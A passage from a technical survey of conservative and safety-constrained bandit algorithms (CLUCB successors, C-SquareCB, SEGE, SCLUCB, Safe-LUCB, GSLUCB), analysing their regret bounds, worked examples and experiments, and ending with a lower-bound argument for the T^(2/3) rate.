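For a company worried about cash, a concern the first ICML reviewer raised in 2016, the important change is that the limit holds with certainty. An earlier algorithm can make the probability of failure δ very small, but its penalty grows with log(1/δ). GenCB avoids this by risking only reward it has already earned, but it needs non-negative rewards and a steady default. If the limit is (1 − α)μ_0 per round from the start, a default whose reward can fall below that amount may break the limit in round 1. With α = 0.1, a bond that averages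 100 and never pays less than 95 is steady enough, because the limit is 90 per round.

Du and colleagues also considered investors who dislike fluctuations. They score an arm by ρ times its mean, minus its variance, and require the learner's score to stay near the default's. Switching between arms with different means adds variance, and the theorem requires ραμ_0 > 2 to cover this. With α = 0.1 and μ_0 = 0.5, ρ must exceed 40. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so a difference of 0.00625 in the mean then outweighs any possible difference in variance, and the theorem covers only investors who hardly care about fluctuations.

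### Lists, sets and sequences of decisions

A film service that recommends ten films at once can explore by replacing one film at a time, which is gentler than showing a few visitors an entirely new list. *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving* (Katariya, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach. In every round, it must be possible to pair the K items shown with the K default items so that at most one shown item is worse than its default partner. The learner builds an optimistic list from upper confidence bounds and a safe list that improves on the default as evidence comes in. It then shows the safe list K times, each time with a different item swapped for one from the optimistic list.

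Testing a new list therefore takes K rounds instead of one, and the regret bound grows by a factor of K − 1. In tests with 200 films from the MovieLens ratings and K = 10, regret stayed below nine times that of an unrestricted algorithm. When the list had to contain one film from each genre, the unrestricted algorithm broke the constraint about 158,000 times, or in one of three rounds.

The constraint counts items regardless of their value. If one film attracts half of all visitors and the other nine attract 5% each, replacing the popular film with a worthless one loses more than half of the list's value, yet the constraint allows it. *Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits* (Takemura, 2023) extends interleaving to features that change from round to round, also with a limit in every round. The meaning of the name has since shifted too. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative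 Linear Bandits* (2026) uses "conservative linear bandits" for a problem in which each individual action must earn at least 1 − α of the baseline's reward.

Zhang, Li and Liu (2019), in *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits*, keep the cumulative constraint for learners that choose a set of items, such as a company assigning tasks to new employees. The value of a set need not be the sum of its parts, so the learner can't add up feature vectors as CLUCB does. They assume that improving any item never lowers the value of the set, which lets the learner compute a lower bound for the set from lower bounds for its items. Their regret bound is of order d² + d√T, up to logarithmic factors. They describe the method as faster than CLUCB because CLUCB has to search an infinite confidence set. But when the baseline is known, the simple formula above gives the result of that search, whereas their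 learner revalues every past set in every round.

In reinforcement learning, actions affect later situations, so checking a single action is not enough. In Garcelon and colleagues' 2020 paper, the learner checks whole policies instead. It makes pessimistic estimates of the value of what it has done so far and of the optimistic policy it wants to try. If the total might be too low, it uses the baseline policy. The regret bounds again show that the constraint doesn't prevent learning.

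These results are similar because Yang and colleagues' budget calculation applies to any base algorithm whose regret after m rounds is at most C√m. For linear bandits, C is of order d, up to logarithms, and the calculation gives a penalty of order d²Δ_0/(αμ_0(Δ_0 + αμ_0)), like CLUCB's. Their lower bounds extend to linear bandits and reinforcement learning in the same way.

### Non-linear models: C-SquareCB and C-FastCB

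The linear methods fail when rewards are far from linear, and neural networks have no confidence ellipsoid to check. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) therefore builds on SquareCB, introduced in *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020). SquareCB needs only a regression method that predicts each action's loss and improves as data arrive. Its rule for choosing actions goes back to a 1999 algorithm by Abe and Long, as *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) explains.

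Deb and colleagues work with costs between 0 and 1, and require the learner's total expected cost to stay below (1 + α) times the baseline's. In each round their first algorithm, C-SquareCB, does the following:

1. It predicts the cost ŷ_a of each of the K actions and finds the lowest prediction, ŷ_min.
2. It gives every other action the probability 1/(K + γ(ŷ_a − ŷ_min)), and the remaining probability to the action with the lowest prediction.
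3. It draws an action from these probabilities.
4. It plays that action if the predicted total cost plus a safety margin is within the limit, and the baseline action otherwise.

For example, if γ = 100 and the predictions are 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70, the probabilities are about 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%. The learner raises γ as it gains experience, so it explores less.

The margin after m learning rounds is 16√(m(Reg(m) + log(4/δ))), where Reg(m) bounds how far the regression method's squared error exceeds that of the best model in its class. As printed, the margin is zero before the first learning round, so the learner could rely on a wrong prediction about an untested action and break the limit immediately. Counting the current round in m fixes this, but it delays learning. With δ = 0.05, Reg = 1, a baseline cost of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the learner must play the baseline for about 740 rounds before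 it can try an untested action. A learner that assumed the worst possible cost of 1 could try one in round 10.

With y_l for the baseline's lowest cost and G = Δ_l + αy_l, the regret is of order

√(KT(Reg(T) + log(1/δ))) + K(Reg(T) + log(1/δ))/(αy_l G).

For a suitable neural network, Reg(T) is of order log T, so the penalty grows slowly with time. Deb and colleagues summarise the penalty as K/α. This is correct if the baseline is always clearly worse than the best action. If the baseline is sometimes optimal, Δ_l is 0 and the penalty grows with 1/α².

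C-FastCB, the second algorithm, replaces T in the main term by L*, the total cost of the best actions, apart from a logarithmic factor. It uses a logarithmic loss for its predictions and the probabilities

ŷ_min/(Kŷ_min + γ(ŷ_a − ŷ_min)).

When the best action's loss is close to zero, even a small difference in loss is strong evidence that another action is worse. With K = 4 actions, γ = 100 and predicted losses of 0.01 for the best action and 0.06 for the second, C-SquareCB plays the second action 11% of the time and C-FastCB plays it 0.2% of the time.

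Both guarantees assume that some model in the class predicts the expected costs exactly. If predictions are off by up to ε, *Beyond UCB* shows that the regret bound of ordinary SquareCB grows by about ε√K per round. C-SquareCB's safety check uses the same predictions, so a model that underestimates costs could also lead it to break the constraint. A check based on observed costs would avoid this. Deb and colleagues considered one but say it would not let them control the number of baseline rounds. Du and colleagues' proof controls that number for any base algorithm with a suitable regret bound, so the obstacle may be specific to Deb and colleagues' analysis.

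The tests use bandit problems made from classification data. Each class is an action, with a loss of 0.01 for the correct class and 1 for any other. Over 5,000 rounds on six data sets, both algorithms had lower regret than a conservative version of linear UCB, and C-FastCB did better than the other on some of the data sets. Both kept to the constraint, while the same algorithms without the check often broke it.

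These are weak tests of safety, because the baseline always chose the same class. With ten equally common classes, such a baseline has an average cost of about 0.90, so for α = 0.1 the limit is 0.99 per round. A learner that was wrong every time would barely exceed it. Deb and colleagues also chose the step size and the amount of exploration by trying many settings on each problem. A company with one live system can't do that without exposing its customers to the bad settings.

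## 2019 to 2020: keeping every round close to the baseline

CLUCB and its successors protect only the running total of reward. Khezeli and Bitar had clinical trials in mind, where one patient's good result can't make up for harm to another. They quote Villar, Bowden and Wason, who observed in 2015 that nobody had yet used a bandit method in a clinical trial, although the methods seemed a near-perfect fit. Khezeli and Bitar suggest that a guarantee in every round could help change this.

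Khezeli and Bitar call an action (δ, b)-safe if its expected reward is at least b with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is over the noise in the earlier data and the learner's own random choices, which both affect the action it picks. The learner knows a baseline action X_0 with an expected reward of at least b_0, and the limit b is lower than b_0. Khezeli and Bitar call the difference b_0 − b an "exploration budget". The learner gets the same budget in every round and can't carry over what it doesn't use.

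They add that a learner without a proven baseline could construct one, because an action of length ‖X_0‖ always earns at least −S‖X_0‖, where S bounds the length of θ. This helps little in practice. In their example, all rewards lie between 0.4 and 2.4, but the best such guarantee is −0.41, so the limit would rule nothing out. Their regret proof also divides by b_0, and it only works if b_0 is positive. A useful baseline therefore has to come from experience.

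### SEGE: mixing a safe action with a random one

Their algorithm is called SEGE, short for Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes the least-squares estimate θ̂ and a confidence ellipsoid with risk δ_t.
2. It finds the greedy action, which has the highest estimated reward.
3. It plays the greedy action if that action's lower confidence bound is at least b and the smallest eigenvalue of V_t is at least c√t, where c is a constant chosen by the user.
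4. Otherwise it plays the mixture X = (1 − ρ)X_S + ρU, where X_S is a safe action and U is a random action from the edge of the available set.

The smallest eigenvalue of V_t, written λ_min below, measures how much data the learner has about the direction it has explored least. If λ_min is 100, the confidence interval for any action of length 1 has a half-width of at most β_t/10.

At first, X_S is the baseline. Once some action has a lower bound of at least b_0, SEGE uses the action with the highest lower bound instead. A standard convex solver can find that action quickly. Finding the action with the highest upper bound, as CLUCB must, is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known.

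The share ρ must be small enough to keep the mixture safe even if U turns out to be terrible. Khezeli and Bitar assume that the available actions form an ellipsoid. If D is its longest diameter, X_S and U are at most D apart, so their expected rewards differ by at most SD. Replacing a share ρ of the safe action therefore lowers the expected reward by at most ρSD:

⟨X, θ⟩ ≥ b_0 − ρSD.

The right side is at least b if

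ρ ≤ (b_0 − b)/(SD).

This calculation uses no data while X_S is the baseline, so the mixture is certain to be safe from the first round. When SEGE switches to an action it has learned about, the mixture is safe with probability at least 1 − δ_t.

In their example the actions form a disk of radius 1 around the point (1, 1), and θ is (0.6, 0.8). The baseline (1.2, 1.9) earns 2.24, and the limit is 80% of that, or 1.792. With S = 1 and D = 2, the largest permitted share is 0.448/2 = 0.224. The worst action in the disk is (0.4, 0.2), which earns 0.4. If the random draw picks exactly that action, the mixture earns

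0.776 × 2.24 + 0.224 × 0.4 ≈ 1.83,

which is still above the limit. The small margin remains because the formula allows for a difference of 2 between the two rewards, while the actual difference is 1.84.

*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) describes safe mixtures with a baseline as a standard technique in this field. Its learner mixes probabilities, while SEGE mixes the actions themselves.

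### Why SEGE keeps exploring

A greedy learner that keeps playing nearly the same action learns almost nothing about other directions and may never correct a wrong estimate. To prevent this, SEGE returns to random mixtures whenever λ_min falls below c√t, which indicates that its data cover some direction too little.

The regret proof treats greedy and exploratory rounds separately. Because an ellipsoid has a curved edge, a small error ε in the estimate of θ leaves the greedy action close to the best one, with a loss in reward of order ε². When λ_min is at least c√t, the squared error after t rounds is of order log t/√t, so the greedy losses over T rounds add up to order √T log T. The expected number of exploratory rounds is of order √T, and each loses at most a constant. The total expected regret is therefore at most C√T log T for some constant C.

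The square root in c√t balances the losses from exploration and greedy play. If SEGE required λ_min to grow like t^a, exploration would lose about T^a and greedy play about T^(1−a), which are equal when a = 1/2. This argument depends on the curved edge. On a set with flat sides, the greedy loss could be proportional to ε itself, and the same schedule would only give a bound of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms.

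The theorem also limits how quickly the risk δ_t may shrink, requiring it to stay above some multiple of e^(−K√t), where K is a constant. Smaller risks mean wider intervals, and if the risks shrank any faster, the intervals could widen faster than the information SEGE collects narrows them. The schedule 6δ/(π²t²) that Khezeli and Bitar use is well within this limit.

In the example, each random mixture adds about ρ²/2 ≈ 0.025 to λ_min, and c is 0.5. If only exploratory rounds counted, as in the proof, SEGE would need about 20√t of them in the first t rounds, or 2,000 in the first 10,000. These rounds also earn less than baseline rounds on average. A random action earns 1.4 on average, so the average mixture earns 2.05, which is 0.35 less than the best action. The baseline earns only 0.16 less than the best action.

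### The comparison with CLUCB

Khezeli and Bitar ran SEGE and CLUCB 250 times each on this example. Unlike CLUCB, SEGE met the per-round limit in every round of every run. But its regret grew faster at first, as one would expect from its use of mixtures. The regret grew more slowly later, when SEGE could play the greedy action more often.

The absence of violations is stronger evidence for the safety of the greedy rounds than of the exploratory ones. The exploratory mixtures are safe by construction while X_S is the baseline, so a simulation adds no evidence there. In the greedy rounds, safety depends on the confidence intervals. The risks δ_t added up to 0.1, so the guarantee allowed about 25 of the 250 runs to contain an unsafe round. None did, which suggests that the intervals are wider than necessary, at least in this problem with two dimensions and a baseline within 7% of the best action.

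### SCLTS and SCLUCB: optimism within the safe set

The next step was to replace the greedy action with a method that explores by itself. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, proposed two such algorithms at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. SCLUCB uses optimism and SCLTS uses Thompson sampling. The baseline may suggest a different action in every round, with a known expected reward r_t, and the learner's action must satisfy

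⟨X_t, θ⟩ ≥ (1 − α) r_t for every t.

The action set can be any closed, bounded convex set that contains the unit ball, and no longer has to be an ellipsoid.

Both algorithms first compute the pessimistic safe set, which here contains every action with a lower bound of at least (1 − α)r_t. SCLUCB then plays the action in this set with the highest upper bound. SCLTS instead adds random noise to its estimate, with more noise in directions where the estimate is less certain, and plays the safe action that would be best if the noisy estimate were correct. SCLTS is easier to compute because SCLUCB has to search over actions and values of θ at the same time.

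The usual proof for optimism fails if the safe set doesn't contain the best action x*. The learner would then choose the most promising action in the safe set, but every action there could be clearly worse than x*. Moradipari and colleagues therefore derived a test that the learner can use to determine when x* must be in the safe set, without knowing which action x* is.

Suppose the baseline falls short of x* by Δ_t in round t, so x* earns r_t + Δ_t. The estimated reward of x* may be too low by one half-width, and the lower bound subtracts another. If no action is longer than L, the half-width is at most β_t L/√λ_min, so the lower bound of x* is at least

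r_t + Δ_t − 2β_t L/√λ_min.

The action x* is in the safe set if this is at least (1 − α)r_t, which is the case if

2β_t L/√λ_min ≤ Δ_t + αr_t.

The right side is never smaller than G = Δ_l + αr_l, where Δ_l is the baseline's smallest shortfall and r_l its lowest reward. The same quantity appears in the analysis of CLUCB. Solving for λ_min gives the test

λ_min ≥ (2Lβ_t/G)².

If the data pass the test, the learner plays its optimistic or sampled action from the safe set. Otherwise it mixes the baseline with a random vector of length 1, as SEGE would, with the share

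ρ = αr_l/(S + r_h),

where r_h is the baseline's highest reward.

Once x* is in the safe set, the standard argument works again. The action that SCLUCB plays has an upper confidence bound at least as high as the true reward of x*, so its reward falls short of that of x* by at most the width of its confidence interval. The regret from these rounds is of order d√T log T, as for linear UCB without a constraint. In SCLTS, the random noise makes the learner optimistic with at least a fixed probability in each round, which gives a larger bound of order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithms.

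### From √T baseline plays to log T

SEGE needs more and more data in every direction because its greedy rounds can't be relied on to explore. SCLUCB and SCLTS only need enough to bring x* into the safe set, and optimism or sampling does the rest. The required λ_min grows with β_t², which is of order log t. Each mixture adds ρ²σ² to λ_min on average, where σ² is the variance of the random vector in the direction where it varies least. The learner therefore needs roughly

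(2Lβ_T/(ρσG))²

mixtures in T rounds. The proof adds two smaller terms for the possibility that the random vectors happen to miss some direction. The number of baseline plays is then of order log T, compared with √T for SEGE.

That is a clear improvement for very large T, but the constants can delay it for many rounds. The table applies both tests to SEGE's example, with the same mixtures, a total risk of 0.1 and a known shortfall of 0.16. It counts only data from exploratory rounds.

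| Total rounds | Exploratory rounds that SEGE needs | Exploratory rounds that SCLUCB needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | all |
| 100,000 | 6,300 | nearly all |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 112,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 63,000 | 124,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 199,000 | 136,000 |

SCLUCB needs fewer exploratory rounds only after about 44 million rounds. The test is so hard to pass because it covers the case where x* is as long as possible and lies exactly in the direction the learner has explored least. A learner that doesn't know Δ_l has to set it to 0, which raises the required λ_min by another 84% in this example.

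The test isn't needed for safety, because every action in the pessimistic safe set meets the limit with high probability, whether or not the data pass. In practice, one could drop the test and play from the safe set as soon as it contains any action. This would keep the safety guarantee but lose the proof of low regret.

### What a stricter limit costs

Moradipari and colleagues summarise the number of baseline plays as growing with 1/α⁴. In their detailed bound, one factor of 1/α² comes from the share ρ, which is proportional to α, and the other can only come from G = Δ_l + αr_l. If the baseline is sometimes optimal, Δ_l is 0 and the main term grows with 1/α⁴, so halving α multiplies it by 16. If r_l is 0.5 and the baseline always falls short of optimal by at least 0.1, halving α from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the main term by about 6.

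CLUCB's bound on its baseline plays is proportional to 1/(αr_l G), while the main term here is proportional to the square of that. For α = 0.1, r_l = 0.5 and Δ_l = 0.1, the factors are about 133 and 17,800. These are upper bounds, and nobody has shown that the whole difference is unavoidable, but a simple calculation suggests that some of it is.

With α = 0.1, the cumulative constraint lets the learner try a possibly worthless action ten times in 100 rounds. The per-round constraint ensures that no patient receives the untested treatment alone, but the learner gets less information. It can use a 10% blend in all 100 rounds, and those blends together are only as informative as one full trial. In general, full-strength exploration yields information in proportion to α, while mixing yields it in proportion to α².

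### When the baseline's reward is unknown

The learner may not know exactly what the baseline earns. A third algorithm, SCLTS2, then compares the lower bound of each action with the upper bound of the baseline:

(lowest possible reward of x) ≥ (1 − α) × (highest possible reward of the baseline).

The test for the best action now has to allow for that action's uncertainty plus 1 − α times the baseline's uncertainty. This replaces the 2 in the eigenvalue test with 2(2 − α), so the required λ_min rises by a factor of (2 − α)², or about 3.6 for α = 0.1. The order of the regret stays the same. The learner still has to know r_l, which determines how much randomness it may mix in.

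SCLTS2 bounds each side of the constraint separately, so it counts their shared uncertainty twice. Cheng analysed the same double counting for the cumulative constraint. When x is close to the baseline action, the two sides share most of their uncertainty, and checking them jointly could be much less cautious.

### The simulations of SCLTS and SCLUCB

Moradipari and colleagues compared SCLTS and SCLUCB with SEGE on 100 random problems in two dimensions, with α = 0.2 and a noise scale of 0.1. SEGE's regret grew faster at the start and varied widely across problems, while the other two had lower and steadier regret. The researchers attribute SEGE's weak start to its heavy reliance on the baseline. SCLTS also did better with larger α, as expected, and in a separate test over 1,000 rounds, the number of times it played the baseline grew roughly logarithmically.

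In one further example, θ is (0.5, 0.4), the baseline action (0.6, 0.5) earns 0.5, and the lower limit on reward is 0.4. SCLTS began with mixtures that earned about 0.475, moved on to better actions within the first 3,000 rounds and never went below the limit.

This result is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. For the stated settings, ρ is 0.067 and each mixture adds only about 0.0022 to λ_min. Even with the smallest possible β_t, the eigenvalue test requires λ_min to reach 69, which would take more than 30,000 mixtures. The simulated learner must therefore have used a weaker test or different constants. Its success is encouraging for anyone who wants to drop the test, but it provides little evidence about the regret bound, whose proof relies on the test.

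The example is also unusually easy because the baseline points almost exactly in the direction of θ, so lengthening it by 28% gives a nearly perfect action. A learner can discover this from the baseline's rewards without exploring any other direction. A harder test would use more than two dimensions and a baseline that points away from θ.

### Why this limit is comparatively easy to meet

The best action always earns at least as much as the baseline, so it meets a limit set below the baseline's reward, with slack Δ_t + αr_t (0.608 in SEGE's example). The learner can therefore aim for the same optimum as it would without a constraint. It only has to narrow its confidence intervals enough to show that the best action is safe. The baseline must also have slack, because with α = 0 the share ρ would be 0 and the learner could not start exploring.

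A limit on a separate quantity, such as toxicity, does not guarantee that the best action falls strictly within the limit. The most effective permitted dose may be exactly at the toxicity limit. The corresponding eigenvalue test would then have 0 in place of G, and it would fail however much data was collected.

### Several learners and several tasks

*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) applies the per-round limit to groups of learners by adapting SCLUCB to N agents that exchange information only with their neighbours in a network. In each episode, a randomly chosen agent picks an action. All agents play it and then repeat it while they average their results. The method assumes that the network is connected and that the agents know the baseline's reward and how quickly information spreads. The stated regret is of order d√(T/N), up to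 logarithmic factors and a factor for communication.

Adding agents helps less than this formula suggests, because part of the confidence radius doesn't shrink as N grows. With the simulation settings, that part is about 3.5, while the part that shrinks is below 0.1 even for a single agent. The measured estimation error after 1,000 rounds was 0.0033 with one agent, 0.0006 with 100 agents, and 0.0005 with 1,000 agents.

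The limit also applies to the average over all agents, so one agent's users may do badly if the other agents' users do well enough. This allows the kind of trade-off that Khezeli and Bitar wanted to prevent. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* similarly rejects averaging over contexts, because slack in one context could offset an unsafe decision in another.

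Lin and Moothedath (2024), in *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Stochastic Bandits with Context Distribution and Stage-wise Constraints*, set a separate limit for each of M tasks, which they assume depend on different parts of one shared parameter vector. The agents know only the context's probability distribution, and they share data through a central server. The agents' regret is of order d√(MT), compared with dM√T if each agent learned alone.

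*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* assumes that the tasks' parameter vectors lie in a shared space of low dimension r, and obtains regret of order √(rMT). Its algorithm uses safe mixtures in a first phase and greedy actions afterwards. It doesn't check the lower bounds of the greedy actions, so their safety depends entirely on accurate estimates. The proof that the estimates are accurate assumes that the actions' feature vectors are independent Gaussian draws, which the paper calls restrictive after the first phase. A greedy learner picks its actions using earlier data, so its choices are likely to violate this assumption.

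There is still no per-round version of the constraint for learners that see only which of two displayed items a user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses a cumulative constraint for this problem and suggests a stricter extension in which every displayed pair would have to meet the baseline's standard.

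## 2019: a safety limit separate from the reward

A power company may want to lower its costs without overloading its lines. The cheapest plan may overload a line, so a limit on load, unlike a limit set below the baseline's reward, can rule out the plan that would otherwise be best. Amani and colleagues presented an algorithm with regret bounds for this kind of problem at NeurIPS in 2019. The bounds depend mainly on whether the best safe action lies strictly inside the limit or exactly on it.

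### The power-grid example

In each round the learner picks an action x from a convex set and observes a loss,

μᵀx + noise,

where μ is an unknown vector. The learner tries to keep its total loss low, and every action must satisfy

μᵀBx ≤ c.

It knows the matrix B and the positive number c, but it never observes the value of μᵀBx.

Amani and colleagues consider a power company that uses prices to manage demand without knowing how its customers will respond. One way to model this is to let x_i be the price change in area i and μ_i the resulting change in demand per unit of price. If costs are proportional to total demand, the loss is the sum of all μ_i x_i. An extra unit of demand in area i adds b_i to the load on a particular line, so the load changes by the sum of all b_i μ_i x_i, which must not exceed the line's spare capacity c. The company knows the b_i from the layout of its network,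 but it has to learn the μ_i from how its customers respond.

The load depends on the same μ as the costs, so the company can also learn something about the load from cost data. In practice it could measure the load with a meter on the line, and in most later papers the learner sees such measurements.

Leaving prices alone (x = 0) changes nothing and is therefore safe, with slack c. Slack at the optimum, which Amani and colleagues call the safety gap, is

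Δ = c − μᵀBx*,

where x* is the best safe action. In a convex action set, positive slack means that the limit doesn't affect the best choice at all. If some unsafe action had a lower loss than x*, a small step from x* towards it would also lower the loss and would still be safe, so x* could not be the best safe action. Whenever the limit rules out all the actions that would otherwise be best, the slack at the optimum is therefore zero.

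### The regret of safety

Let μ̃_t be the vector in the confidence set that makes the optimistic action x_t look best. The regret proof for linear UCB relies on the inequality

μ̃_tᵀx_t ≤ μᵀx*,

which holds as long as x* is among the actions the learner can choose.

A safe learner can only choose from the pessimistic safe set, which contains the actions with

μ̂ᵀBx + h_t(x) ≤ c, where h_t(x) = β_t √((Bx)ᵀV_t⁻¹Bx).

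Here μ̂ is the least-squares estimate and h_t(x) is the half-width of the confidence interval for μᵀBx. If x* lies exactly on the limit, the upper end of its interval is above c as long as any uncertainty remains. The learner then cannot choose x*, and the inequality can fail.

Amani and colleagues therefore split the regret of round t into two parts:

(μᵀx_t − μ̃_tᵀx_t) + (μ̃_tᵀx_t − μᵀx*).

The first part is the learner's error about the action it plays. As in ordinary linear UCB, these errors sum to order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The second part, which they call the "regret of safety", is zero or negative whenever x* is in the pessimistic safe set, but otherwise it can be positive in every round.

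### Safe-LUCB

Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases. For the first T′ rounds it plays random actions from the set

‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S,

where S bounds the length of μ. All these actions are safe because μᵀBx is at most S‖Bx‖, which is at most c. The power company would make random price changes so small that they could not overload the line even if customers responded as strongly as possible. Like SEGE's mixtures, these are diluted versions of stronger actions, with x = 0 as the baseline.

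The random actions cover all directions. Let λ₋ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over these actions. Once T′ is large enough, a bound for random matrices shows that with high probability

λ_min(V) ≥ λ + λ₋T′/2.

In the second phase, Safe-LUCB plays the optimistic action from the pessimistic safe set and updates its estimates after every round. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its actions are safe.

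Finding the optimistic action is hard here, as it is for CLUCB. For their simulations, Amani and colleagues therefore replaced the ellipsoid with a larger region that has flat sides and only 2d corners. The lowest loss then occurs at one of the corners, so the learner can solve one convex problem for each corner and take the best result. This change makes the confidence radius √d times as large.

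### When the best safe action has slack

As in the analysis of SCLUCB, x* passes the safety check once its slack covers two half-widths, provided the true μ is in the confidence set:

2h_t(x*) ≤ Δ.

The half-width h_t(x*) is at most β_t‖B‖L/√λ_min, where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can lengthen a vector. This leads to SCLUCB's eigenvalue test with Δ in place of G and an extra factor for B:

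λ_min ≥ (2β_T‖B‖L/Δ)².

Since λ_min grows in proportion to T′, the learner needs about

T′ = 8L²‖B‖²β_T²/(λ₋Δ²)

exploratory rounds. The only factor that depends on T is β_T², which is of order log T. After these rounds, x* is in the safe set and the regret of safety is at most zero. The total regret is therefore of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, as it would be without a limit.

Amani and colleagues also describe a variant whose exploration phase doesn't grow with T. It intersects each new confidence set with the earlier ones, so an action that passes the check once never fails it later.

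In both versions the learner has to know Δ, or at least a positive lower bound on it, to decide when to stop exploring. SCLUCB2, which Moradipari and colleagues adapted from SCLUCB for this problem in 2020, has the same requirement. It makes a small random move whenever λ_min is too low, rather than having a separate first phase. Its regret is also of order √T when the slack is positive, and the paper does not cover the zero-slack case.

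### When it lies on the limit

With Δ = 0, no amount of exploration brings x* into the safe set, but a scaled-down version of it can still get in. Consider the action αx*, which points in the same direction but is shorter. Its constraint value is αc and the half-width of its interval is αh_t(x*), so it passes the check if

α(c + 2h_t(x*)) ≤ c, or α = c/(c + 2h_t(x*)).

The loss of x* is assumed to lie between −1 and 1, so playing αx* instead of x* costs at most 1 − α, which is at most 2h_t(x*)/c. The optimistic choice looks at least as good as αx* really is. The regret of safety in each round is therefore at most

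2β_T‖B‖L/(c√λ_min),

which shrinks like 1/√T′ as the exploration phase gets longer. Over T rounds this adds up to order T/√T′, while exploration itself costs up to order T′. The table shows these two orders for a million rounds, without constants or logarithms.

| Exploratory rounds T′ | Regret from exploring | Regret of safety T/√T′ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
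| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The two are equal at T′ = T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This bound also holds if the slack is positive but the learner doesn't know it.

The constants are again large. When d = 4, c = 0.5, δ = 0.01, and R, S, L, λ and ‖B‖ are all 1, the recommended exploration phase in the general theorem is about 143,000 rounds out of a million, and the regret bound is about 880,000. Always playing x = 0 gives a regret of at most a million. With a known slack of 0.1, the formula for positive slack gives an exploration phase of almost 1.2 million rounds, which is longer than the whole run. Knowing the slack shortens the exploration phase only if the slack is above about 0.29.

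### GSLUCB: estimating the slack

A company that doesn't yet know the best plan is unlikely to know how much spare capacity that plan would leave. Amani and colleagues therefore proposed a modified algorithm, GSLUCB, which estimates this slack during the exploration phase. It initially caps exploration at the length used for zero slack. After each random action, it computes a lower bound Δ_t on the slack and works out how many exploratory rounds would be enough if Δ_t were the true slack. It moves to the second phase once it has played that many.

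To find Δ_t, the learner computes the best safe action and its slack for every v in the confidence set, then takes the smallest slack. If the action set is convex, Δ_t is zero when the limit affects the best choice for even one v in the confidence set, so GSLUCB can stop early only once it has ruled out any such effect.

The calculation is hard in general, and Amani and colleagues carried it out only for a finite number of arms. For each arm, the learner considers the values of v for which that arm is safe and at least as good as every arm it can then be sure is safe. It finds the arm's smallest slack over these values, then takes the minimum over all arms. With finitely many arms, the slack can be positive even if the limit excludes a better arm. But if the slack is zero, there may be no scaled-down version of the best arm to play, and the learner can lose a constant amount in every round.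 The finite-arm version of the theory therefore assumes that the slack is positive. It also assumes that at least one arm is in the small initial safe set.

In simulations with 15 arms and four features, averaged over 20 random problems, GSLUCB did much better than Safe-LUCB with an assumed slack of zero, and came close to the version of Safe-LUCB that was given Δ. GSLUCB has no separate regret bound, but its worst-case regret is no higher than order T^(2/3), because it never explores longer than Safe-LUCB would with zero slack.

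### What happens without the exploration phase

The random actions reduce reward at first, but skipping them led to much higher regret in a test by Amani and colleagues. The problem had two features and 100,000 rounds, and every action between (−1, −1) and (1, 1) was available. With 1,054 exploratory rounds, the safe set contained the best action when the second phase began. When the algorithm instead chose optimistically from the start and let the safe set grow by itself, the set still did not contain the best action after 50,000 rounds.

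This problem was not difficult by the standards of the theory, since the best action, (−1, −1), had a constraint value of −2.26, far below the limit of 0.9. A rough calculation with the standard ellipsoid suggests that the learner failed because the initial safe set is longest along a line almost perpendicular to (−1, −1). The optimistic learner plays along that line and learns only about it. It can take only short steps in other directions, and even under the most favourable values of μ, a short step looks worse than the action it already knows. The learner ends up near (−0.81, 0.86), where its loss in every later round is about −0.69, which is 0.25 higher than the best action's loss of −0.94.

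Safe-UCB had a similar weakness in the experiments with SafeOpt, where it tended to ignore the edge of the safe set. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) also reports generally poor regret for UCB without an exploration phase. The comparison covered 30 random problems in which the learner could measure the quantity subject to the safety limit.

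### Is the T^(2/3) rate necessary?

Amani and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could improve on T^(2/3) when the slack is zero. The 2019 paper on Thompson sampling partly answers this, with a proof that yields order √T if the limit is a cap on the reward itself (B = −I in the loss notation), as when an engineer wants the highest output that stays below a fixed level. Each reward then also measures the limited quantity, so a learner that plays close to the optimum keeps reducing its uncertainty about which actions near the optimum are safe. For a general B, the reward from x* may carry no information about whether x* is safe.

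No later paper seems to have settled the general case, but a short argument shows that T^(2/3) is unavoidable there. Suppose an action consists of two numbers with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. The loss is −x₁ + m·x₂, and the limit is

(1 + m)·x₁ ≤ 1,

where m is unknown. This fits the 2019 model with μ = (−1, m). If m = 0, the best action is (1, 0), which lies exactly on the limit. If m is a small positive number ε, any x₁ above 1/(1 + ε) is unsafe.

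Now suppose that m = 0. A learner that can't rule out m = ε must keep x₁ at or below 1/(1 + ε), so it loses about ε per round, or εT in total. Only the x₂ part of an action gives information about m. With unit-scale noise, the sum of x₂² over all rounds must be of order 1/ε² to distinguish the two cases. But each unit of |x₂| leaves one less unit for x₁, so the regret in each round is at least |x₂|, which is at least x₂². Distinguishing the cases therefore adds regret of order 1/ε². The learner's total regret is at least the smaller of εT and 1/ε², up to constants, and for ε = T^(−1/3) both equal T^(2/3).

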